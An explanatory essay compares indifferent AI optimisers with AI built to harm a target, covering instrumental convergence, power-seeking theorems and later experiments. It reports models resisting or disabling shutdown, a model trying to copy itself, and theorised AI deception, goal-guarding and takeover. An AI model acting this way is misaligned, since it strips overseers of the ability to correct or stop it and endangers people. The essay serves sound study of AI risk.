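# Indifferent AI and AI built to harm: two models of catastrophe compared

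## What separates an AI indifferent to people from one built to harm them?

Arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe involve two kinds of machine. An indifferent optimiser pursues a goal that gives no weight to people's welfare, and if it destroys people, it does so in the course of pursuing that goal. A system built to harm has been given the goal, by its builder, of causing a bad outcome for a specified person, group or population, called its target. Either machine might kill a great many people, and both would ordinarily be called "evil AI", but they work towards different outcomes. The usual way to make that difference precise is to treat a goal as a number.

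### Goals as scores

A goal here means a rule that gives a number to every way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes that satisfy the goal better. Economists and AI researchers call such a rule a utility function. An optimiser is a system that estimates what each available action would lead to and takes the one with the highest score. When it can't be sure of the results, it takes the action with the highest average score, weighted by probability. None of this requires feelings. A chess program ranks positions and plays the move that leads to the best one, without any hostility toward its opponent.

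The standard example of an indifferent optimiser is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose score is the number of paperclips in existence. According to Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a reference entry on a website for AI safety researchers, such a system would try to raise its own intelligence, but only because that would yield more paperclips. Intelligence is therefore an instrumental goal, while paperclips are the final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Human life, learning and joy are not part of the score. The example uses paperclips because they carry so little emotional weight, but a worthier goal can end the same way. An optimiser with the goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by killing every human being.

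A finished system may also pursue a different goal from the one its builder wrote down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who first told the paperclip story, has since said that he meant it to describe a case in which people give a system one goal and its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary from outside. Many readers instead took the story to be about a factory owner who asks for paperclips and gets too many.

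### Harm as by-product, as aim and as means

The paperclip maximiser's score is *p*, the number of paperclips, and does not include the target's welfare, *w*. The simplest system built to harm has the score −*w*, so every loss to the target is a gain. To tell the two apart, we can make the target slightly worse off, hold everything else about the outcome fixed, and see whether the score changes. The paperclip maximiser's score stays the same, while the score of the system built to harm goes up. Below, "hostile" describes a score that goes up in this test.

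A good deal of harm fits neither description well. Suppose a program locks a hospital's files and scores only the ransom it collects. With the ransom held fixed, the patients' welfare makes no difference to the score, so by the check above the program is an indifferent optimiser. Yet it has a reason to hurt the hospital that the paperclip maximiser lacks, since the hospital pays because of the damage. The damage is only a means of getting money, so the reason to do it disappears if the hospital pays at once or easier money turns up elsewhere. A system with the score −*w* would still have a reason to do damage in those cases, because lowering the target's welfare directly raises its score.

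The paperclip maximiser can go from harming people as a by-product to harming them as a means. While it only uses the matter that people are made of, their deaths do not help it make paperclips. Once people try to switch it off, stopping them becomes useful to its goal. This is an instance of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals.

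### An illustration with four outcomes

The numbers in the following table are invented. Zero means no welfare, as when a person is dead, and a negative number means a life worse than not being alive.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Target's welfare | Everyone else's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. People flourish | 10 | +100 | +100 |
| B. The system kills everyone quickly and uses their matter | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
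| C. The system keeps everyone alive in misery | 900 | −100 | −100 |
| D. Only the target suffers | 10 | −100 | +100 |

The paperclip maximiser uses only the first column and picks B. A system that minimises everyone's welfare picks C, because the other two columns add up to −200 for C, compared with +200 for A and 0 for both B and D. A system that minimises only the target's welfare could pick either C or D, because the target's welfare is −100 in both.

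The paperclip maximiser prefers B to C only because B yields 100 more paperclips. It would pick C if miserable captives could make 1,001 paperclips, or A if flourishing people could. Indifference therefore doesn't guarantee people a quick death or any other particular outcome. The minimiser of everyone's welfare picks C whatever numbers are in the first column. This assumes that a life can be worse than no life. If welfare could never fall below zero, the worst such a system could do to people would be to reduce their welfare to zero, and killing them would achieve that as well as anything else.

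C and D tie because the system that minimises the target's welfare is hostile to the target but indifferent to the rest of humanity. Almost anything could break the tie. If its builder also gave it a hundredth of a point per paperclip, C would score 109 and D 100.1, and the system would make everyone miserable for the sake of a few hundred paperclips. A builder who wants to hurt one group and spare everyone else has to make the score reward sparing them, for example by adding their welfare to it. D then scores 200 and each of the other outcomes scores 0. Hostility and indifference describe how a score relates to particular people, so one machine can be hostile to some and indifferent to others.

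### Wiener's two devils

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, drew a similar contrast well before anyone wrote about paperclip maximisers. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he described science as a game against disorder and wondered which of two devils was the scientist's opponent.

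The Augustinian devil is named after Augustine of Hippo, the theologian who held that evil was a lack of good. This devil is disorder itself, a measure of human weakness with no power of its own. Discovering how it works may take all of a researcher's ability, but the discovery remains valid because the devil does not change its behavior to confuse anyone. The Manichaean devil, named after a religion of late antiquity in which good and evil are rival powers, is an opponent who means to win. It keeps its policy secret and changes it as soon as people begin to work it out. It also bluffs like a poker player, partly to win the hand and partly so that nobody can ever safely assume it isn't bluffing.

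An indifferent AI and one built to harm people call for different habits. Wiener observed that a chess player's results depend on his worst moments, because his opponent will exploit any mistake, while a research physicist's depend on his best moments, because nature won't. Confusing the two situations does harm either way. A scientist who expects nature to deceive him wastes time guarding against tricks that nobody will play, and one who is used to working without deception is easily duped in war and politics.

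The indifferent optimiser roughly matches Wiener's Augustinian devil, and the system built to harm roughly matches his Manichaean one. The match is imperfect because Wiener distinguished his devils by their tactics, while the definitions above distinguish machines by their goals. A crude program that deletes one man's files every night has a hostile goal but uses no tricks. A capable paperclip maximiser has no hostile goal, yet the Alignment Forum entry predicts that it would try to keep people from switching it off or changing its goals, which could well give it reason to conceal its plans. Wiener found the distinction less clear in living nature, where a germ that medicine seemed to have beaten may mutate as if to undo the doctors' progress. Whether a machine resists correction depends on its abilities and situation as well as its goal.

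Wiener worried mostly about the literalness of decision-making machines. He retold *The Monkey's Paw*, a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a father wishes for a sum of money and gets it from his son's employer as consolation for the son's death at the factory. The wish specified the money but not the son's safety. Wiener's two warnings about such machines both concern indifference: a machine that cannot learn would be just as literal, and one that can learn need not decide as its owners would have.

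### How a system becomes dangerous

Another way to sort dangerous AI systems is by how and when they became dangerous. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, distinguished four causes: someone makes the system dangerous on purpose, someone does so by mistake, its environment makes it dangerous, or it becomes dangerous independently by changing itself. Each can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways.

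| | On purpose | By mistake | From the environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Robot soldiers and cyber weapons; sabotage by a programmer or tester | Bugs; goals that disregard human safety | A complete AI extracted from an extraterrestrial signal | Unplanned traits that emerge as a system improves itself |
| After deployment | Orders to harm others; a hacker who alters the goal | A misheard or badly thought-out command | A cosmic ray that flips one bit in the hardware | A system that behaves well for years and then turns on people |

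The same pathway, or cause, can produce quite different scores. The "on purpose" column includes weapons whose goal is to kill, but also safe systems that someone lies to or gives harmful orders. It also includes the sign flip, a change from plus to minus (or the reverse) that makes a system minimise what it was meant to maximise. In Yampolskiy's example, a hacker reverses the sign in a system for curing cancer, which then tries to maximise the number of cancer cases. That system differs from the optimiser that vaporises humanity to eliminate cancer in the same way that outcomes B and C differ, since maximising cases requires a great many living patients and eliminating them requires none.

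His term "malevolent" also covers more than "hostile". His category of design mistakes includes systems that work exactly as intended but that outsiders reject. He wrote that an AI the Islamic State built to enforce Sharia law might count as malevolent in the West, and one the West built to enforce liberal democracy might count as malevolent in the Islamic State. Calling such a system malevolent is a judgment of its builder's values, and the system's objective need not reward harm to anyone. He thought that most safety research at the time dealt with poor design and neglected deliberate malevolence, which he considered the most dangerous case.

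In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They started from Yampolskiy's scheme for classifying causes because it was simple, comprehensive and often cited. Before any coding began, the team separated intent from cause to make the scheme usable. Coders still found "cause" too broad, so the team replaced it with "actor". A reviewer then objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since a person who kills with a gun is an actor but the gun is not. The team changed the term to "entity". In the final version, each risk has an entity (a human, an AI, or other), an intent (intentional, unintentional, or other) and a timing.

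The most common combination of actor, intent and timing in the database is a human acting intentionally after deployment, which accounts for 18% of all risks. The second, at 14%, is an AI causing harm unintentionally after deployment. These figures show how often documents describe a risk, not how likely it is.

The "intentional" share also includes risks from AI that is indifferent rather than hostile. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition does not separate harm that a system foresees, as an indifferent one might, from harm that it aims at, as a hostile one does. A paperclip maximiser that predicts its factories will kill everyone meets the definition, even though deaths do not affect its score. The coding supports this reading. Of the risks that the database files under AI systems pursuing their own goals in conflict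 with human ones, 51% are labelled "AI" and "intentional".

### Why misuse and accident are different categories

Policy discussions tend to use a shorter list. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, starts from the common usage, in which accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways and misuse risks come from people who use AI systems maliciously. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted that analysts had described both well but argued that some dangers fit neither category, such as the ways AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence.

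Negligence is also hard to classify. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss), one reader took the post to mean that much, perhaps most, of the danger lies in negligent but unintended events, somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, another commenter, thought that "accident" covers these cases, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing.

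The more serious difficulty in comparing indifferent and hostile machines is that "misuse" describes a person's purpose, while "hostile" describes the objective a system is scored on. Someone who has a language model write fake news for political gain commits misuse, and Slattery and colleagues give this case as an example of Yampolskiy's "on purpose, after deployment" pathway. The model can produce the text without any goal of harming anybody. Most deliberate harm with present-day tools is presumably of this kind, where only the user intends harm. An engineer can also create a hostile machine by accident, by carelessly reversing a sign in its objective so that it works against the people it was meant to serve.

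Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a person who wants everyone dead starts a paperclip maximiser to kill them. This is misuse by any ordinary standard, but the machine is still an indifferent optimiser, and it picks outcome B just as it would if a careless company had switched it on. Its owner's hatred does not affect how it scores outcomes, so if he later decided that his victims should suffer first, it would have no reason to comply.

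## Why would an AI that bears no ill will cause a catastrophe?

An indifferent optimiser gains nothing from anyone's suffering, so the claim that it would destroy people needs an argument. The argument is that almost any goal gives a capable machine reasons to gather resources and resist interference, and people depend on some of the same resources. The main statements of this argument date from 2003 to 2014, before there were large language models to test it on. Later work has made parts of it mathematically precise and shown how much other parts depend on their assumptions.

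### Where the paperclip maximiser came from

The usual source for the paperclip maximiser is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University. It concerns superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom first used paperclips to show that a machine need not have human motives. Its only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist any attempt to change that goal. He later used them to illustrate a design mistake, in which a well-meaning team of programmers gets the goal wrong and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

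Yudkowsky has also claimed the idea, telling the podcaster Sam Harris in 2018 that it was his as far as he knew. The Alignment Forum entry traces it to a message he sent to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. The earliest such message anyone seems to have found is from March 2003, the same year as Bostrom's paper, so the dates don't show who thought of it first. In Bostrom's version the programmers choose the wrong goal themselves, but Yudkowsky has said he meant something different.

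Yudkowsky's entry *Paperclip maximizer* gives a more exact definition. The score is the total number of seconds that all paperclips last over the lifetime of the universe. The machine therefore never has enough paperclips, and guarding existing ones adds as much to the score as making new ones that last equally long. The machine doesn't have to be a perfect planner, since it compares only the actions whose consequences it has worked out.

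The Alignment Forum entry also describes a machine that converts all available matter into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Another machine, meant to increase the number of smiles as a stand-in for happiness, rearranges human faces to produce them. The second machine's score refers to people but measures only their smiles, so the machine is as indifferent to their happiness as the paperclip maximiser is to their lives.

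### Intelligence does not choose the goal

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) formulates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Planning works equally well whether the goal is to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis therefore contradicts many people's first reply to the paperclip story, that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to see that paperclips are pointless.

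The main philosophical objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths, and that understanding them would motivate it to act well. Bostrom offered several replies. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and have no motivation to act on it. If he was wrong, the thesis could still be true, because a machine might be excellent at planning but lack whatever ability is needed to fully understand morality.

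Bostrom also borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, he always prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

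Read this way, the thesis is modest, and even some sceptics accept its practical implication. When Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to name the premise he rejected, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of the premise too full of jargon to judge.

Under the thesis, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible but not necessarily likely. Bostrom separately claimed that it would probably be easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. Later critics have concentrated on this claim, which depends on how engineers build such machines.

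### Different goals, similar plans

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), an early systematic account of what such a machine would do, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He described several "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of his conference presentation, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), applies the idea to a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

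If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so being switched off scores very badly and the robot has a reason to prevent it. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to break into other machines and take theirs. If its designers forbid it to modify its own program, it could write a second program to do the forbidden calculations. Omohundro doubted that adding barriers would work, since a capable system would treat each one as another problem to solve.

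The robot would also protect its goal. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to change its goal to burning them. Judged by the original goal, the change is a disaster, so an agent that can foresee it has a reason to prevent it. A paperclip maximiser would have the same reason to prevent even well-meaning programmers from correcting its goal, because the correction would mean fewer paperclips.

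Bostrom called this instrumental convergence and listed five goals that many intelligent agents would be likely to share:

- staying in existence
- keeping the same final goals
- becoming more intelligent
- improving technology
- acquiring resources

He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody feels an urge to file a tax return, but most adults file one because not filing would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

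Neither writer claimed that these tendencies always hold. An agent might change its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, for example by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent in a conflict might also give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and then make sure its rivals know. Rivals would have reason to believe the threat because the agent would now want to carry it out. An indifferent system could therefore give itself a hostile goal for purely practical reasons.

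Of the five goals, acquiring resources is the most directly dangerous to people, and a modest final goal does not necessarily limit it. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its probability of success can always raise that probability slightly. It therefore has no reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and nothing else would raise its score.

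### Why capability matters

A weak paperclip maximiser is only a nuisance, because its owner can unplug it. The argument therefore also depends on the machine becoming capable enough to overcome human opposition. Bostrom suggested in his 2003 paper that the first superintelligence might have no rivals because of its skill at planning and the technology it could invent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the argument to a wide audience, he called such a lead a "decisive strategic advantage".

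In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) described one way a machine might gain power over the physical world. The machine works out how to design proteins, persuades laboratories to make them, and uses them to build tiny factories that can copy themselves and rearrange matter. He imagined this taking about a week and said he was speculating. He argued more generally that a machine could gain such power by combining small advantages, much as a hacker combines minor security flaws to take control of a computer.

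The catastrophe could also be gradual. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a research group's summary of the case, includes a version in which AI systems slowly accumulate money, influence and other resources because they are better at getting them than people are. People eventually lose control of the future without any single decisive event.

Good behaviour from a machine that still needs people would prove little, because it has every reason to cooperate with them whatever its final goal. Bostrom (2012) warned that a machine whose goal was to calculate digits of pi would stop cooperating, without any change in that goal, as soon as it expected to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

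AI Impacts judged the argument suggestive but not watertight. It thought each premise had a substantial probability, which makes the risk worth taking seriously but does not make catastrophe certain. It also pointed out that corporations pursue narrow goals and command more resources than any individual, yet have not wiped out humanity, so a defender of the argument has to explain how advanced AI would differ. The natural answer is that corporations depend on human staff and customers and compete with one another, while a superintelligence might do neither. That answer again rests on the premise about capability.

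### People as material and people as obstacles

Bostrom gave two reasons in a footnote why an indifferent machine would harm people. People might be threats, and they are certainly physical resources. Yudkowsky's chapter contains the best-known statement of the second reason. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but it can use your atoms for something else.

Taken literally, the remark about atoms exaggerates how useful human bodies would be to a machine. All of them together make up roughly a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and a machine short of carbon or iron would find far more in the ground. But people need much more of the planet than their bodies take up, including farmland, fresh water, sunlight, breathable air and a tolerable temperature. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research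 Institute, describes how an expanding network of factories and power plants could make the planet too hot for life, killing people for whom the machine had no particular use.

People could obstruct a machine by switching it off, changing its goal, or building a second superintelligence to compete with it. Yudkowsky and Soares gave particular weight to the last possibility, since even a machine safe from ordinary weapons might have to share the universe with a rival. AI Impacts also noted that people would oppose a machine whose goals threatened them, which would give the machine a reason to remove them before they could act.

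The two reasons matter most at different times. The AI has the strongest incentive to deceive or disable people early on, when they still control the electricity supply, the factories and the armies and can obstruct it most. By the time it is powerful enough to take the planet apart, people may hardly be an obstacle, and competition for land, energy and matter becomes the more important reason.

The AI's two reasons for harming people, getting resources and avoiding shutdown, go away under different conditions. If it had plenty of material from uninhabited places, it would have less reason to use people's surroundings, but it would still have a motive to stop people from switching it off. An AI with no objection to being switched off might still use up the water supply without ever fighting anyone. With either motive, the AI could leave people alone wherever doing so didn't interfere with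 its goals.

### Most goals favour keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues turned part of the instrumental convergence thesis into a theorem. They studied Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of choice. The model consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a numerical reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy yields as much reward as possible.

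Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, someone switches it off for good. If it goes right, it can choose room A, B or C, where it will stay forever. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four final states (off, A, B and C) in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that cares about its long-run reward turns right. The robot therefore stays on under three-quarters of these reward assignments, although none of them explicitly includes survival as a goal.

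The theorem extends this kind of counting to much larger environments. It applies to environments with a certain symmetry, where, roughly, one choice leads to every kind of future that another does, plus some more. Swapping rewards between states then turns any goal that favours the choice with fewer futures into one that favours the choice with more. So for most ways of distributing the rewards, an optimal policy keeps the larger set of futures within reach. Environments in which someone can switch the agent off often have this symmetry, because being off is a single state, while staying on leads to many.

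The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, which real training rarely produces.
- "Most" counts every way of assigning rewards to states equally, including a huge number that no engineer would ever choose. If a company deliberately gave "off" the highest reward, the robot would turn left however many other goals favour turning right.
- "Power" means the ability to reach many futures and collect reward in them. A robot that turns right at the junction has more power than one that turns left, but it has not taken anything from anybody.

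### When a score leaves something out

The second result, from Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), comes closer to explaining why indifference does harm. The paper models a person who cares about several features of the world and a machine whose score includes only some of them. All the features draw on the same limited resources. Under the paper's assumptions, a machine that keeps raising its score eventually pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

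Suppose a city has 100 megawatts of electricity for factories, trains, water pumps and hospitals. People's welfare is the sum of the square roots of the megawatts each use receives, so the first megawatt for hospitals does more good than the fiftieth. The programmers of the city's AI forgot the water pumps and hospitals, so its score adds up only the square roots for factories and trains.

| Stage | Factories | Trains | Water pumps | Hospitals | AI's score | People's welfare |
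|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 49 | 49 | 2 | 16 |
| Early improvement | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 49 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum score | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the AI makes people better off, because the factories and trains were short of power. Anyone watching welfare rise from 16 to 20 might conclude that the score was a good one. After that, each gain in the score harms people more than it helps them. The final step, which takes the last megawatt from the pumps and the last from the hospitals, raises the score by about 0.14 and lowers welfare by about 1.86. The AI bears patients no ill will. It moves the power because a megawatt adds a little to its score in a factory and nothing in a hospital.

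The harm in the end state depends on how the features combine. Adding the square roots treats electricity for trains as a substitute for electricity for hospitals, so people lose less than a third of their best possible welfare. If people need all four features to live, it makes more sense to multiply the roots. Welfare then starts at 49, rises to 625, falls back to 49 and ends at zero. The AI makes the same choices in both versions.

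This result also has limits. In the model, every omitted feature competes with the scored features for resources, and none of them helps the scored features. If the factories needed healthy workers, the AI would keep some of the hospitals running to serve its own goal. The model also assumes that nobody corrects the AI along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better if the score can refer to every feature of the world or if they can revise it as the AI works. The theorem is therefore most worrying for an AI that no longer needs people and that people can no longer correct, the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky had in mind.

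### What the philosophers dispute

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, tested the convergence thesis with decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve their desires, and choices that give them more options later. The last bias agrees with the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources and self-preservation, and concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for expecting catastrophe.

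A bias is also weak evidence of what an agent will probably do. If an agent has 100 options and is twice as likely to seize a power station as to choose any one of the others, it still does something else 98% of the time. Turner's junction made the tendency look strong because the robot had only two ways to go. Real agents have far more options, and a defender of the argument has to show that a large share of those options involve taking control away from people.

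David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raised a related objection in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He argued that the leading theorems face five challenges and do not establish the kind of power-seeking that would threaten humanity. Even if a theorem shows that a robot will avoid being switched off, concluding that the robot will disempower the human race requires further facts about its abilities, its opportunities and the resistance it would meet, which the theorem does not provide.

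In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepted that there is some truth in calling power a convergent instrumental goal. But he doubted that this helps much with prediction, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. For example, a laboratory gives more power than a shipping fleet to an agent that wants to cure a disease, but less to one that wants to move grain. Tarsney found instrumental convergence more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since control over everything would include both the laboratory and the fleet.

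His conclusion is closer to Bostrom's own qualified argument than to the claim that any AI would seize everything. Bostrom's strongest claim was that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would seek unlimited resources. He allowed that an agent might not find expansion worthwhile if its technology made expanding take too many resources, and that an agent surrounded by equals might have nowhere to expand. The philosophical objections count most against the idea that ordinary AI systems will grab power as a matter of course, and less against the idea that a machine would do so if it could realistically win. For such a machine, the dispute is about whether anyone will build it and what its goals will be.

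### Are language models anything like this?

Today's AI systems began as language models, which learn by predicting human text. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, argued that this undermines the classic argument. The step from "any goal is possible" to "a bad goal is likely" often treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would be compatible with human survival. A model that learns by imitating people should instead end up with roughly human goals and reasoning. Salib and Goldstein found it hard to imagine a current model counting and recounting a pile of paperclips until it had consumed the world.

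That image rules out only the most extreme case. A system can protect its access to a server, or collect more computing power than it needs, without counting anything compulsively. AI Impacts raised the doubt more generally. Horses have goals of a sort and do useful work, but they do not single-mindedly reshape the world to fit one goal, and a horse that did would probably be worth less to its owner. If the same is true of AI, companies may be able to sell capable assistants without building a maximiser.

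Salib and Goldstein pointed out that their own case is weaker for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, which go through a second stage of training that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that found strategies no human had taught it. Training that rewards results does less to keep a model close to human methods. Developers have relied on such training more heavily since the essay appeared in May 2025, so the fact that models learn by imitating humans is now less reassuring.

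A human-like system can still be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein observed that people themselves fight wars over scarce resources. They expected AI systems and people to compete in a similar way, with each side's conduct depending on what it expects of the other. Such competition carries much of the danger that the classic argument describes, even if the AI has no strange goal and is not a perfect maximiser.

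Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the reassurance more thoroughly. In their account, developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody chooses the goals that result. They compared this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain no energy. They also argued that training on difficult tasks rewards persistence, so a system that learns to get past obstacles will behave as though it wants things. The comparison with evolution shows how a goal can drift from what a training process selected for, but not how far any particular AI's goals will drift. AI Impacts noted that people's values differ widely. A trained system's values might fall within that range.

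A different doubt is that language models may be too erratic to pursue any goal for long. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, examined this by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and dividing their errors into bias, which repeats from one run to the next, and variance, which differs between runs. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "incoherence". Across the tasks and leading models measured, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, though in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

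Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as both bias and variance fall. Suppose a model's error consists of two units of bias and two of variance, which makes its incoherence 50%. If training cuts bias to half a unit and variance to one unit, incoherence rises to 67%. Averages over many tasks are also a poor guide to rare cases, and the classic argument requires only one sufficiently capable system that pursues its goal consistently. The finding does weaken the assumption that more capable systems automatically behave more like ideal maximisers.

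### Tests for instrumental goals

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues tested AI models directly for instrumental goals. They suspected that such goals would appear more often in models trained by direct reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, than in models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. Their leading example of the first kind was OpenAI's o1. To compare the two, they built a benchmark, InstrumentalEval, that gives a model a goal and checks whether it pursues intermediate goals that nobody asked for. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

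Omohundro predicted that the chess robot would copy itself, and the model's assigned goal had nothing to do with survival. But the result is at most suggestive evidence for the theory. Commercial models differ in size, data and safety training as well as in the type of reward, so a gap between them may not come from reinforcement learning. Their training data also includes a lot of fiction and commentary about AIs that copy themselves. A model could produce such a plan because it calculated that copies would help it make money, or because it was imitating the AIs in those stories.

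In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish had models work through a series of easy mathematics problems on a computer, then warned them that the computer was about to shut down, which would leave the remaining problems unsolved. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the experiment, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. The rate changed considerably with the wording and placement of the instructions.

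Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models might have been confused about which instruction came first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they repeated the experiment with a clearer prompt stating that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models they tested stopped resisting. This counts against the idea that those models valued survival for its own sake. It is compatible with instrumental convergence, which predicts that a system will resist shutdown when staying on serves its goal, but will have no such reason to resist once its goal ranks compliance higher. The clearer prompt worked because the models followed it, whereas in the classic argument the makers can no longer change the machine's goal by asking.

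## What does a system built to harm a specific target do differently?

A system built to harm a specific target needs three parts that an indifferent optimiser can do without: a way to recognise the target, a model of what is bad for the target, and an objective that keeps the system going until the harm is complete. A paperclip maximiser, for example, needs a great deal of information about metal but hardly any about people, except where they get in its way.

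### The parts of a harmful goal

Suppose two machines operate in a valley where a thousand villagers live. The copper machine's score is the number of tonnes of copper it digs up, and the hostile machine's score is −*w*, where *w* is the villagers' welfare.

Unlike the copper machine, which has to recognise copper, the hostile machine has to tell villagers from everyone else, using something like a list of names or a set of photographs, and it will make mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 villagers have scattered through a country of a million people, and the machine's test is right 99% of the time for villagers and non-villagers alike. It picks out 990 villagers and 9,990 other people, so about 91% of the people it picks out are not villagers.

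Harming a stranger doesn't lower the machine's score, so the risk of doing so gives it no reason to hold back, and each person it has picked out has a 9% chance of being a villager. The same reasoning applies to the 989,020 people it ruled out, who include 10 villagers that the test missed. If doing harm takes little enough effort, the machine gets its best score by harming the whole country.

The hostile machine also needs an estimate of *w*, because to lower the villagers' welfare it has to predict which events would lower it and by how much. The copper machine can treat the villagers as moving obstacles. A machine that looked after the villagers would need the same predictions as the hostile machine. The two would differ only in whether *w* has a plus or a minus sign in front of it, so an accidental sign flip could turn one into the other.

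The builder of a hostile machine can also measure the villagers' welfare badly. If he measured it by their bank balances, the machine would empty their accounts but might leave their health, families and homes alone. What the score omits can therefore be spared, whereas in the earlier example of the city's electricity, people lost whatever the score omitted.

Finally, the goal has to refer to a result. A program that sends one threatening letter and stops has followed a harmful instruction, but it won't do anything more if the recipient throws the letter away. Under the score −*w*, a letter that changes nothing doesn't raise the score, so the machine has a reason to try something else. Each further loss to the villagers raises the score until they have nothing left to lose.

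A builder could set an end point, such as the destruction of the village hall, but the machine might not stop once the hall is destroyed. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, it could go on inspecting the ruins and preventing anyone from rebuilding.

### Why retreat and surrender don't help

If the villagers move to the next valley, the copper machine has no reason to follow them unless that valley also has copper. The hostile machine's score depends on what happens to the villagers, wherever they live, so its best plan is to follow them. Hiding may lower its chance of finding them, which might be enough against a machine with little fuel or a poor test. But the machine still has a reason to keep searching as long as it might find them.

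The villagers might instead hand over the valley, their money and their tools. The copper machine would then have what it was working for, at least until the copper ran out. For the hostile machine, the surrender would serve its goal only as far as the loss hurt the villagers, and it would also give the machine more resources for hurting them further.

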